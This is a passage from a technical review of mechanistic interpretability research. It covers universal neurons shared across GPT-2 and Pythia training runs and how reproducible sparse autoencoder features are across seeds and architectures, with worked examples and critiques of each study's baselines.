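In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small but from another family. A neuron with a closely correlated partner in one model usually had one in the others too. For the universal neurons, the best correlation differed by an average of 0.105 between the model where it was highest and the model where it was lowest. Partners also tended to be at similar depths.

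Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal, and the count depends heavily on the choice. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tried three thresholds on the GPT-2 small models at three-quarters of the way through training. They counted 11.33% of neurons as universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6.

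The matching is many-to-one, so several of the 1,253 neurons can share a partner. Many of these neurons are near-duplicates, so there could be considerably fewer than 1,253 distinct partners.

These percentages also can't be compared directly with those from the 2015 image classifiers, where 8% of conv4 units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. Li and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. A neuron with a correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.3 would pass their test but fail this one.

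### What the universal neurons respond to

Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons usually have large weights and a strongly negative input bias, so their input to GeLU is negative on most tokens and occasionally very positive. The inputs of the other neurons are roughly normally distributed.

We would expect this if universal neurons each respond to one property and the rest respond to mixtures. A neuron that detects one rare property rarely activates, while the activation of a neuron that sums many unrelated contributions tends towards a normal distribution. Two models could easily learn the same rare property but are unlikely to mix many properties in the same proportions.

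To find out what the neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token as having or lacking some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of a neuron's variance the label accounts for. These tests and manual inspection turned up several families:

- Unigram neurons, the most common family, respond to one particular word or word fragment and are mostly in the first two layers. A subfamily responds to single letters and to tokens that begin with them, and covers 18 of the 26 letters.
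- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one. One is active almost exactly when that token contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, whatever the token. They are concentrated in the first three layers.

Other universal neurons respond to grammatical properties or to topics, such as places in Canada or medical text.

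Gurnee and colleagues conclude that universal neurons usually have a clear interpretation, but they don't report what share of the 1,253 their tests could explain, or how other neurons would perform on the same tests. Zhou and Klindt (2026) make a comparison of this kind in *Complete or Sparse*. In GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, neurons that scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability tended to have a closer best match in another model, though the relationship was weaker than in vision models. Zhou and Klindt used single words as inputs, so their result provides little evidence about neurons that depend on context. They also did not subtract a rotated baseline.

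### Roles that recur without matching neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for universality in the weights. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the vector that passes from block to block. Comparing the fixed vector with each token's output weights shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower the probability of such a set.

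In all five medium models, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights showed largely the same pattern. This result concerns only how many neurons of each type a layer contains, so it doesn't require matching individual neurons across models.

Looking at neurons with large weights revealed another role. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had some of the largest weights in the model but almost no direct effect on any token's score. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, and a last-layer neuron can only affect the output.

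They propose that the neuron acts through the normalisation step before the output, which divides the final vector by its size. The neuron makes the vector larger in a direction that the tokens' weights hardly use, so after normalisation all the scores shrink together. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 0.88. Halving both scores leaves the first token ahead but lowers its probability to 0.73. The neuron therefore makes the model's predictions less certain without changing the ranking of tokens.

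When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at high values, the model's uncertainty did rise, much more than for 20 randomly chosen neurons in the last two layers. They call this an entropy neuron and also found one in GPT-2 small. In some cases a higher activation made the model more certain, so the full mechanism may be more complicated. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later studied entropy neurons in more detail in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, and also describe them as acting through the normalisation step.

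### Few shared neurons, or little in common?

The 1.27% figure shows that few neurons are universal, not that the five models have little in common. The first conclusion depends on the threshold and on defining a counterpart as a single neuron with a high linear correlation, but the share is small at every threshold that Nandan and colleagues tried.

The second reading fails because the baseline removes the evidence that would bear on it. In the second row of the table of constructed cases, the two layers have the same subspace and the same distances between all inputs, yet every neuron's excess correlation is about zero. Two layers with nothing in common would also score about zero. Telling these cases apart requires a score such as CCA or CKA, which Gurnee and colleagues did not compute. The matching distribution of prediction and suppression neurons suggests that the models have a good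 deal in common.

Content that two models share may lie along directions that are not neurons. For example, *SharedSAE* (2026) matched single dimensions of the vector that passes between blocks in different language models, and the median best correlation was only 0.14. But one model's activations could be rebuilt from another model's SAE features with little extra loss in next-token prediction. As with the class-token vector in vision transformers, we have less reason to expect shared axes in this vector than among the hidden neurons.

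Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion is narrower than the second reading. They write that individual neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours" and suggest repeating the experiment with learned dictionaries of features.

### Universal neurons during training

Nandan and colleagues compared the five GPT-2 small models at three checkpoints during training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 was 4.74% after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. Most of the final number were already present a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show when they first appeared.

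The last figure is higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16% for fully trained models, but the two studies applied the threshold differently. Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of models separately, while Gurnee and colleagues first averaged over four partner models. A neuron that matches well in only one of the four can pass the pairwise test and fail the averaged one, so the higher figure doesn't mean that universal neurons disappeared late in training.

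More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle layers. If universality at the two checkpoints were unrelated, only about 6% would remain universal. The study did not measure how much the other neurons changed over the same period. If all neurons had largely stopped changing by 100,000 steps, that alone would explain why the universal ones persisted.

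Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of the universal neurons to zero. The models' next-token probabilities changed substantially and their loss rose, while removing non-universal neurons had little effect. The changes were largest when the universal neurons were in the first layer. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the early layers contain many unigram neurons, which seem to add detail about the current word.

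However, the comparison is hard to interpret because the size of the control group is unclear. Nandan and colleagues describe removing all the non-universal neurons, but those would be about 95% of the total, and it is hard to believe that removing them would barely affect a language model's performance. They may have removed a smaller sample, but they don't say whether it matched the universal group in number. The control neurons would also need to have weights of similar size, since universal neurons tend to have large weights and removing any neurons with large weights might do similar damage.

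### Larger models

Gurnee and colleagues found a lower share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, and suggested that these neurons may be rarer in larger models. But Pythia-160M is about the size of GPT-2 small and has about the same share as GPT-2 medium, so something other than size must matter too. Gurnee and colleagues left the question open until someone could train larger models from several seeds. As of October 2026, no such replication appears to have been published.

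The closest work, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), compares language models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, with up to about 30 billion weights. It counts two neurons as a match if each is the other's most correlated partner. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At that rate, a model with 50 times as many neurons has 7 to 15 times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by a factor of 3 to 7.

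This agrees with the suggestion that the share falls with size, but the two GPT-2 models don't fit the power law well. It predicts that GPT-2 medium has 1.6 to 2 times as many universal neurons as GPT-2 small, but medium has fewer, 1,253 compared with about 1,530.

The two methods also measure different things, because Dravid and colleagues require no minimum correlation and use no rotated baseline. If, again, a layer had 4,096 uncorrelated neurons and the other model had a randomly rotated copy, about half of the neurons would be in mutual best pairs, with correlations of only about 0.06. Dravid and colleagues tested untrained networks and shuffled inputs, and both gave few matches, but neither control tests the axes separately from the geometry.

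There is some evidence that the matches are more than accidents of geometry. As the models grew, the matched neurons became more selective, while the unmatched ones did not. Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The feature of rank *r* has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and $s_r$ is the ratio of signal to interference in the neuron that represents it most cleanly. A network with *N* neurons chooses these ratios to solve

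$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\; \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. At the optimum, an extra bit of cleanness is worth the same for every feature that gets any, so $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is constant. This gives $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. Putting this into the budget shows that $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features clean enough to match across models. If two neurons carry the same feature with ratio *s* and unrelated interference, their correlation is *s*/(1 + *s*), so a ratio of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

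The observed exponents would require a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ independently, so the power law does not test the model. The growing selectivity of the matched neurons is a better test, because the model predicts it for any $\beta$ above 1. However, the number of matches did not rise steadily with size in DINOv3, a family of vision models whose training constrains the intermediate representations.

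## Sparse autoencoder features that recur when only the SAE's seed changes

Gurnee and colleagues suggested repeating their search with SAE features. This requires a control, because the features also depend on the SAE's seed. Researchers measure this effect by retraining only the SAE on the same language model with a new seed and counting how many features recur. A match rate between two models is hard to interpret without this figure.

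Features are also easier to compare when only the SAE's seed changes. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations of the same layer, so their decoder vectors lie in the same space. The cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Shared features and orphans

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. (An MLP is the part of a transformer block that contains the hidden neurons.) They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the SAEs' starting weights differed.

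Besides its decoder vector, each feature *j* has an encoder vector $w_j$, which determines when it is active:

$$a_j(h) = \max(0,\; w_j\cdot h + \beta_j),$$

where $\beta_j$ is a constant. Most of the SAEs in this section are TopK SAEs, which then keep only the *k* largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero.

Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one, once by the cosines between decoder vectors and once by the cosines between encoder vectors. The distribution of cosines for the matched pairs had two peaks, one high and one low. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, and called it an orphan otherwise. 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, only 30% were shared.

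The threshold is far above chance. Pythia-160M's activation space has 768 dimensions, and the best of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. The matching method matters little here, since taking the best partner for each feature gave almost the same share.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the features in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each new SAE, only 1.3% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8$). Features must therefore differ greatly in how reliably they recur, which can't be seen from a single match rate.

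Orphans are often meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation predicted which texts activate it. Features that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average. But one orphan, which responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1, although its cosine similarity with its partner was only 0.10. A clear explanation therefore doesn't show that a feature would recur. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

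### Wider dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose found that a smaller share of features recurred when they made the dictionaries larger. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) found the same decline with TopK SAEs on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. The paper matched decoder vectors one-to-one with a threshold of 0.7.

| Features in each SAE | Active features per text (*k*) | Features matched across seeds | Share |
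|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The number of matches keeps rising even though the share falls. Increasing the dictionary from 4,096 to 32,768 features adds 14,292 matches, about one for every two extra features. Width may not explain the whole fall in the last row, because *k* doubles there too, and Paulo and Belrose found that raising *k* also reduces overlap.

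Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory in which every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list of *M*. An SAE with room for only *m* of them should learn the most common ones. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature *i* is active, and let $p_{(j)}$ be the *j*-th largest of these shares. Under some conditions, including the right sparsity, they prove that a nearly optimal SAE recovers every atomic feature for which

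$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)},$$

where *C* doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. In other words, a feature is safe if it is common compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary, taken together. Two seeds should agree on these features and may disagree on the rest.

Other results in the paper support this. In a 4,096-feature SAE, 72.6% of the features had a match in each of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 features each. Common features were generally more likely to persist. Wider SAEs therefore seem to keep most of the features that narrower ones learn and add less reproducible ones. But far more features recur than the theorem guarantees. If the frequencies fall with the square of the rank, the number it covers grows only as the square root of *m*. For the widest SAE in the table, that is 181, up to a constant factor.

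Paulo and Belrose's results only partly fit the theory. The most frequently active features appeared in all nine of their SAEs and the least frequently active in just one, but many orphans were active more often than the average shared feature.

### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer of GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual feature recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the vector that passes between blocks at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features, *k* = 64 and a billion tokens each. For every feature *i* in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contain a feature with a similar decoder vector:

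$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\, \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\} .$$

Here $d_j^{(s)}$ is the decoder vector of feature *j* in SAE *s*, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average of $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75, so on average three quarters of one SAE's features had a match in another. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because the test ignores encoder vectors. The model, layer and dictionary size also differ.

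Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. The paper concentrates on these two groups, but 38% of the features belong to neither.

As a baseline, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, so recurrence depends on what the language model has learned, not only on the text or the SAE training. Automatic explanations of the random model's features could still score highly, which is further evidence that a good explanation doesn't show that a feature is reproducible.

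In the trained model, unstable features mostly detect spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable features more often detect constructions such as "no longer". Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1% of explanations for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones.

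To test how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of *N* randomly chosen stable features to zero, and separately those of 4*N* unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because these are active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing the stable features substantially lowered the share of variance that the SAE explained, while removing the unstable ones hardly changed it. GPT-2's next-token loss followed a similar pattern when they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction without the removed features.

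Unstable features outnumber stable ones four to one, which more than makes up for their firing less often, but not for their weaker activations. Stable features reach high activations more often, and a feature's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its activation. Unstable features therefore matter little partly because they are weak. Their weakness may also be why they vary between seeds, since the training loss hardly depends on which weak features an SAE learns.

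Still, some unstable features must help to reduce the loss, because training can shift stable features towards them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often. After a short period of further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but some of its features had shifted towards directions that recur less often.

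The recurrence rate also depends on the type of SAE. The table shows four of the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the same GPT-2 layer. The ReLU SAE is trained with a penalty on the sum of activations instead of a fixed *k*, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
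| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap across seeds with ReLU SAEs, and they cite earlier work in which more than 90% of features recurred in smaller ReLU SAEs. But ReLU SAEs explain less of the variance. In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable features fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

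Width had no consistent effect in this study. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The fall in the Gemini table therefore doesn't hold in general, and a figure for one model, layer and type of SAE can't serve as the baseline for another.

### Different axes for the same subspace

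An unstable feature could be missing from the second dictionary altogether, or the second SAE could describe the same subspace with different axes. A small example shows how the axes can differ. Suppose one SAE's decoder vectors are the four standard axes, $e_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ to $e_4 = (0,0,0,1)$, and another's come from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose columns are at right angles:

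$$b_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad b_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad b_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad b_4 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1) .$$

Both dictionaries span the whole four-dimensional space, so their subspaces are identical. But every cosine between an *e* and a *b* is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature passes the 0.7 threshold and the match rate is zero. In 768 dimensions, the same construction gives cosines of about ±0.04.

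Two dictionaries with the same span needn't be equally good for an SAE, which also has to be sparse. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) takes only one of the standard axes but all four Hadamard vectors. Sparsity would normally settle the choice, unless the data happen to suit both dictionaries equally well. Suppose the layer only ever produces the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Then

$$e_1 + e_2 = b_1 + b_2, \qquad e_1 + e_3 = b_1 + b_3, \qquad e_1 + e_4 = b_1 + b_4 ,$$

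so each dictionary rebuilds every input exactly from two features, each with an activation of 1. The training loss is the same for both, and the seed decides which one the SAE learns. A single additional input can break the tie. The vector (0, 1, 1, 0) is $e_2 + e_3$, but in the Hadamard dictionary it is $b_1 - b_4$, and activations can't be negative.

Peng and colleagues prove that if the atomic features occur in every combination of the allowed size, their strengths vary enough, and their directions meet certain conditions, then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity can reconstruct all the activations exactly. This guarantee doesn't extend to features that occur in only a few combinations.

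Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of decoder vectors in GPT-2 SAEs, which counts how many dimensions a set of vectors fills and gives little weight to barely used ones. For equal numbers of features, the unstable ones filled 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions and the stable ones 80% to 81%. They then took the main directions of one SAE's unstable features. The span of these directions contained nearly as much of another SAE's unstable decoder vectors as of the first SAE's own. They conclude that unstable features often reflect different choices of axes within a shared subspace.

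The evidence that unstable features come from different choices of axes within a shared subspace is suggestive but not conclusive. The shared subspace is large, at roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Two SAEs could also produce the same result without describing the same content. If each SAE drew its unstable decoder vectors at random from a distribution in which some directions are more likely than others, individual vectors would rarely match, but with enough vectors the main directions of the two sets would agree closely. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a different choice of axes explains every unstable feature.

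A test of the mechanism used artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed. The features they learned for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces spanned by these learned features were more similar across seeds than random subspaces would be.

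A different choice of axes within the plane can't fully explain the 25% recurrence rate. A cosine of at least 0.7 corresponds to an angle of at most about 46 degrees, so four evenly spaced features are enough to match any direction in the plane. Either each SAE had very few features in the plane, or many of the learned features pointed partly out of it. The simulation still shows that features confined to a few dimensions are hard to recover individually.

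### What should count as the same feature

With the three inputs in the Hadamard example, $e_2$ and $b_2$ are both active on the first input and on no other, with the same strength. They are the same feature if we compare when they are active, but not if we compare their decoder vectors. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three criteria:

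- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the decoder vectors.
- Activation similarity is $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_k] / \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[a_k^2]}$, averaged over inputs. It is 1 if the two activations are always in the same proportion and 0 if the features are never active together.
- Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each feature is removed.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity provably don't constrain each other. Either can be 1 while the other is 0, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose two SAEs each have a cat feature and a dog feature, and all four features have the same decoder vector. One SAE's cat feature and the other's dog feature then have a decoder similarity of 1, but their activation similarity is 0 on texts that mention only one of the animals.

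Causal similarity depends on both. If the rest of the model were linear, with a matrix *J* taking the layer's activations to the output, it would be

$$\text{causal}(j,k) = \text{activation}(j,k)\times\cos(J d_j,\, J d_k) .$$

Under this formula, features that are rarely active together can't have similar effects overall, but features with quite different decoder vectors can. In the Hadamard example, $e_2 - b_2 = \tfrac12(-1,1,1,1)$. If moving along this direction doesn't change the later layers' output, removing $e_2$ has the same effect as removing $b_2$, although their cosine is only 0.5. Real models are not linear, so the formula holds only approximately and for small changes.

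In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) measured effects directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li matched features across SAE seeds by decoder cosine, then ablated each feature by subtracting its contribution from the layer's activations and running the later layers on the result. A matched pair passed if the squared difference between the output changes from its two ablations was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

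Across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when one SAE had random decoder vectors, or when Li shuffled the matches among the sampled features, so the test is hard to pass by accident. The failures among the trained SAEs show that a one-to-one matching can pair many features that aren't interchangeable.

Li also computed the same error at the edited layer, without running the later layers. It equals

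$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where *c* is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity and *r* is the ratio of the two features' overall activation strengths. Predicting a pass whenever this error was at most 0.25 gave the wrong answer for at most 1.3% of matched pairs in any setting on the main test images.

The formula also shows how lenient the usual threshold is. For a given *c* and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, which occurs when $r = c\rho$. An error below 0.25 therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if both features are active on exactly the same parts of the images. Li's alternative rule, which uses only the two features' vectors, requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, so many pairs that other studies count as the same feature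 would fail it.

Suvorikova and colleagues let a feature correspond partly to several others, rather than judging only whether it has a match. Their method resembles soft matching between neurons, but weights each feature by its energy (its mean squared activation) instead of weighting all features equally. In one comparison between small SAEs, two features responded most to the words "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's energy, so the second feature covers a good deal more than the first.

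Suvorikova and colleagues also found that weak features account for much of the disagreement between seeds. In three language models, weak features that together held about 10% of the energy contributed 28% to 40% of the total dissimilarity, while the strongest features, with about 50%, contributed only 16% to 29%. This fits the masking test on GPT-2, although they compared activations rather than decoder vectors.

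### Match rates and shared seeds

Researchers can count matches in several ways, even with a fixed similarity measure and threshold. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) defines three match rates for comparing the features of one SAE, A, with those of another, B. The one-way rate lets several features in A match the same feature in B. The one-to-one rate uses each feature at most once, pairing the most similar features first. The mutual rate counts a pair only if each feature is the other's best match.

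Suppose A has features at 0, 10 and 20 degrees in a plane, B has features at 12, 50 and 180 degrees, and the threshold is again 0.7. The best partner for all three features in A is the one at 12 degrees, so the one-way rate is 100%. One-to-one matching pairs 10 with 12 and 20 with 50, which gives 67%. Only 10 and 12 are each other's best partners, so the mutual rate is 33%. Apart from ties, the rates always come in this order, because every mutual pair is also a one-to-one pair and every one-to-one pair counts towards the one-way rate.

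Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs with different seeds on three language models and on copies pruned by setting a share of the weights to zero. The mutual rate at a threshold of 0.7 was only 1.1% to 3.9%. A likely reason for the low rate is that the SAEs were trained on only 1.5 million tokens, compared with a billion or more in the studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. The strict definition of the mutual rate is unlikely to be the main reason, because both of those studies found that one-to-one matching and best-partner matching agree for nearly all features.

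The mutual rate between SAEs trained on an original model and on a lightly pruned copy was higher, at about 50% to 80%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the difference reflects real effects of pruning, not the variability of SAE training. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If both SAEs started from the same random weights, the shared starting point alone could produce many matches.

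A shared starting point could also explain their most surprising result, that rarely active features survive pruning best. In Gemma 3 1B with the smallest 30% of its weights removed, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most active fifth. A rarely active feature gets few updates during training, so it may stay close to its initial direction in both SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. All of its SAEs started from the same seed, so matches between features in neighbouring layers may be partly due to their shared starting weights. Comparisons between models avoid this problem if the SAEs have different seeds. A suitable baseline is then the rate at which features recur across seeds within one model, using the same type of SAE.

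## Sparse autoencoder features matched between different models

The cosine between two decoder vectors is a useful measure of similarity within one model, but it means very little between two models, because their axes may be unrelated. If the models have different widths, the cosine is undefined. If they have the same width but one model's activations are a randomly rotated copy of the other's, the two decoder vectors for the same feature will usually have a cosine near zero.

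Researchers therefore match features by correlating their activations on the same text, much as Li and colleagues matched the units of image classifiers.

### What an SAE ignores

Matching by activation only solves the problem if the SAE itself doesn't depend on the axes. Suppose the second model's activation vector is *Qh* whenever the first model's is *h*, where *Q* is a rotation. Take an SAE trained on the first model and rotate its encoder vectors, its decoder vectors and its constant:

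$$w'_j = Q w_j, \qquad d'_j = Q d_j, \qquad b' = Q b .$$

A rotation preserves dot products, so every feature has the same activation as before:

$$a'_j(Qh) = \max(0,\; Qw_j\cdot Qh + \beta_j) = \max(0,\; w_j\cdot h + \beta_j) = a_j(h) .$$

If $\hat h$ is the first SAE's reconstruction of *h*, the rotated SAE reconstructs $Q\hat h$, and its error is $\lVert Qh - Q\hat h\rVert^2 = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$. The error and the number of active features are both unchanged, so the training loss is too. The same argument works in reverse, so the best dictionary for the second model is a rotated copy of the best dictionary for the first. (Real training is not quite so indifferent to rotation. Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate.)

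If *A* is a general invertible linear map, we can still keep all the feature activations by using $(A^{-1})^\top w_j$ as the encoder vectors and $A d_j$ as the decoder vectors. But the reconstruction error becomes $\lVert A(h-\hat h)\rVert^2$, which gives more weight to errors in the directions that *A* stretches, so a different dictionary may now be better.

For example, suppose a layer produces only the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), equally often, and the SAE has one feature and no constant term. A feature along the first axis leaves a squared error of 1 on the second vector, while a feature along the second axis leaves an error of 4 on the first, so the SAE learns the first axis. If another model's layer stretches the second axis by a factor of 3, its vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 3). A feature along the first axis now leaves an error of 9, while one along the second still leaves 4, so an SAE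 trained on this layer learns the second axis. The two layers differ only by an invertible linear map, but their SAE features are never active on the same input.

Stretching a representation doesn't affect feature matching when the dictionary reconstructs it exactly, because there is no error to reweight. The dictionary for the square in the worked example has four features, one for each corner. The turned and stretched copies also have four features with the same pattern of activity, so feature matching gives a correlation of 1 for both. Unit correlation was only 0.71 for the turned copy, and CKA was only 0.78 for the stretched one.

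Matching SAE features between models applies the 2015 permutation test after learning new axes for each layer from that layer's own activations. A high match rate is not evidence that the models share neurons. If two layers have exactly the same geometry, their features should match as well as those of two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds.

### Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made an early comparison of two one-layer transformers, both neuron by neuron and feature by feature, and found features that respond to the same concepts in both models. This design is useful because the networks stay the same and only the axes used to describe their activations change. However, each feature is usually matched from a larger pool of candidates than each neuron is, which can favor features.

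*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one that studied subspace match, extended the comparison to different architectures by comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Instead of attention, which lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens, Mamba uses a running state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on the Pile, use the same tokenizer and have 768-dimensional activations, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24.

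Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models and ran the models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they took the highest correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer. They then repeated the search in two easier settings. In the first, they replaced Mamba with a Pythia model trained from another seed. In the second, they compared the original Pythia model with itself, using a new set of SAEs.

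| Compared with Pythia-160M | What differs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with new SAEs | SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia from another seed | SAEs and model seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | SAEs, model seed and architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs alone lowers the mean correlation from 1 to 0.81. Changing the language model's seed lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture by only 0.02 more, so most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba features comes from the SAEs. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so has 589,824 candidates for each Pythia feature instead of 294,912. A feature in layer *l* of Pythia usually had its partner around layer 2*l* of Mamba, at the same relative depth. A repeat with RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, gave nearly the same results, with slightly lower correlations.

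These are high figures, but they lack a null baseline. Wang and colleagues did correlate Pythia's neurons with the closest equivalent in Mamba and found almost no similarity. That is a good reason to prefer features, but it doesn't show how well unrelated features would score, because features are active much more rarely than neurons. If two features are active on *n* and *m* tokens of a large sample, always with the same strength, and *o* of those tokens are the same, their correlation is about

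$$r \approx \frac{o}{\sqrt{nm}} .$$

A feature that is active on a single token correlates at 0.5 with any feature that is active on that token and three others, and at 1 with any feature that is active only on that token. With half a million candidates, some rare features will have such matches by chance. Repeating the search with the texts shuffled for one of the models would show how many matches arise this way.

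A second useful control would be to count how many of Pythia's features still have a close match in an untrained Mamba, with random weights. With the trained Mamba, more than 30% had a partner with a correlation above 0.95. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to one particular token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Both models receive that token as input, so they could share such a feature without having learned anything about language. Features that respond to something more complex typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below 0.2 were mostly impossible to interpret.

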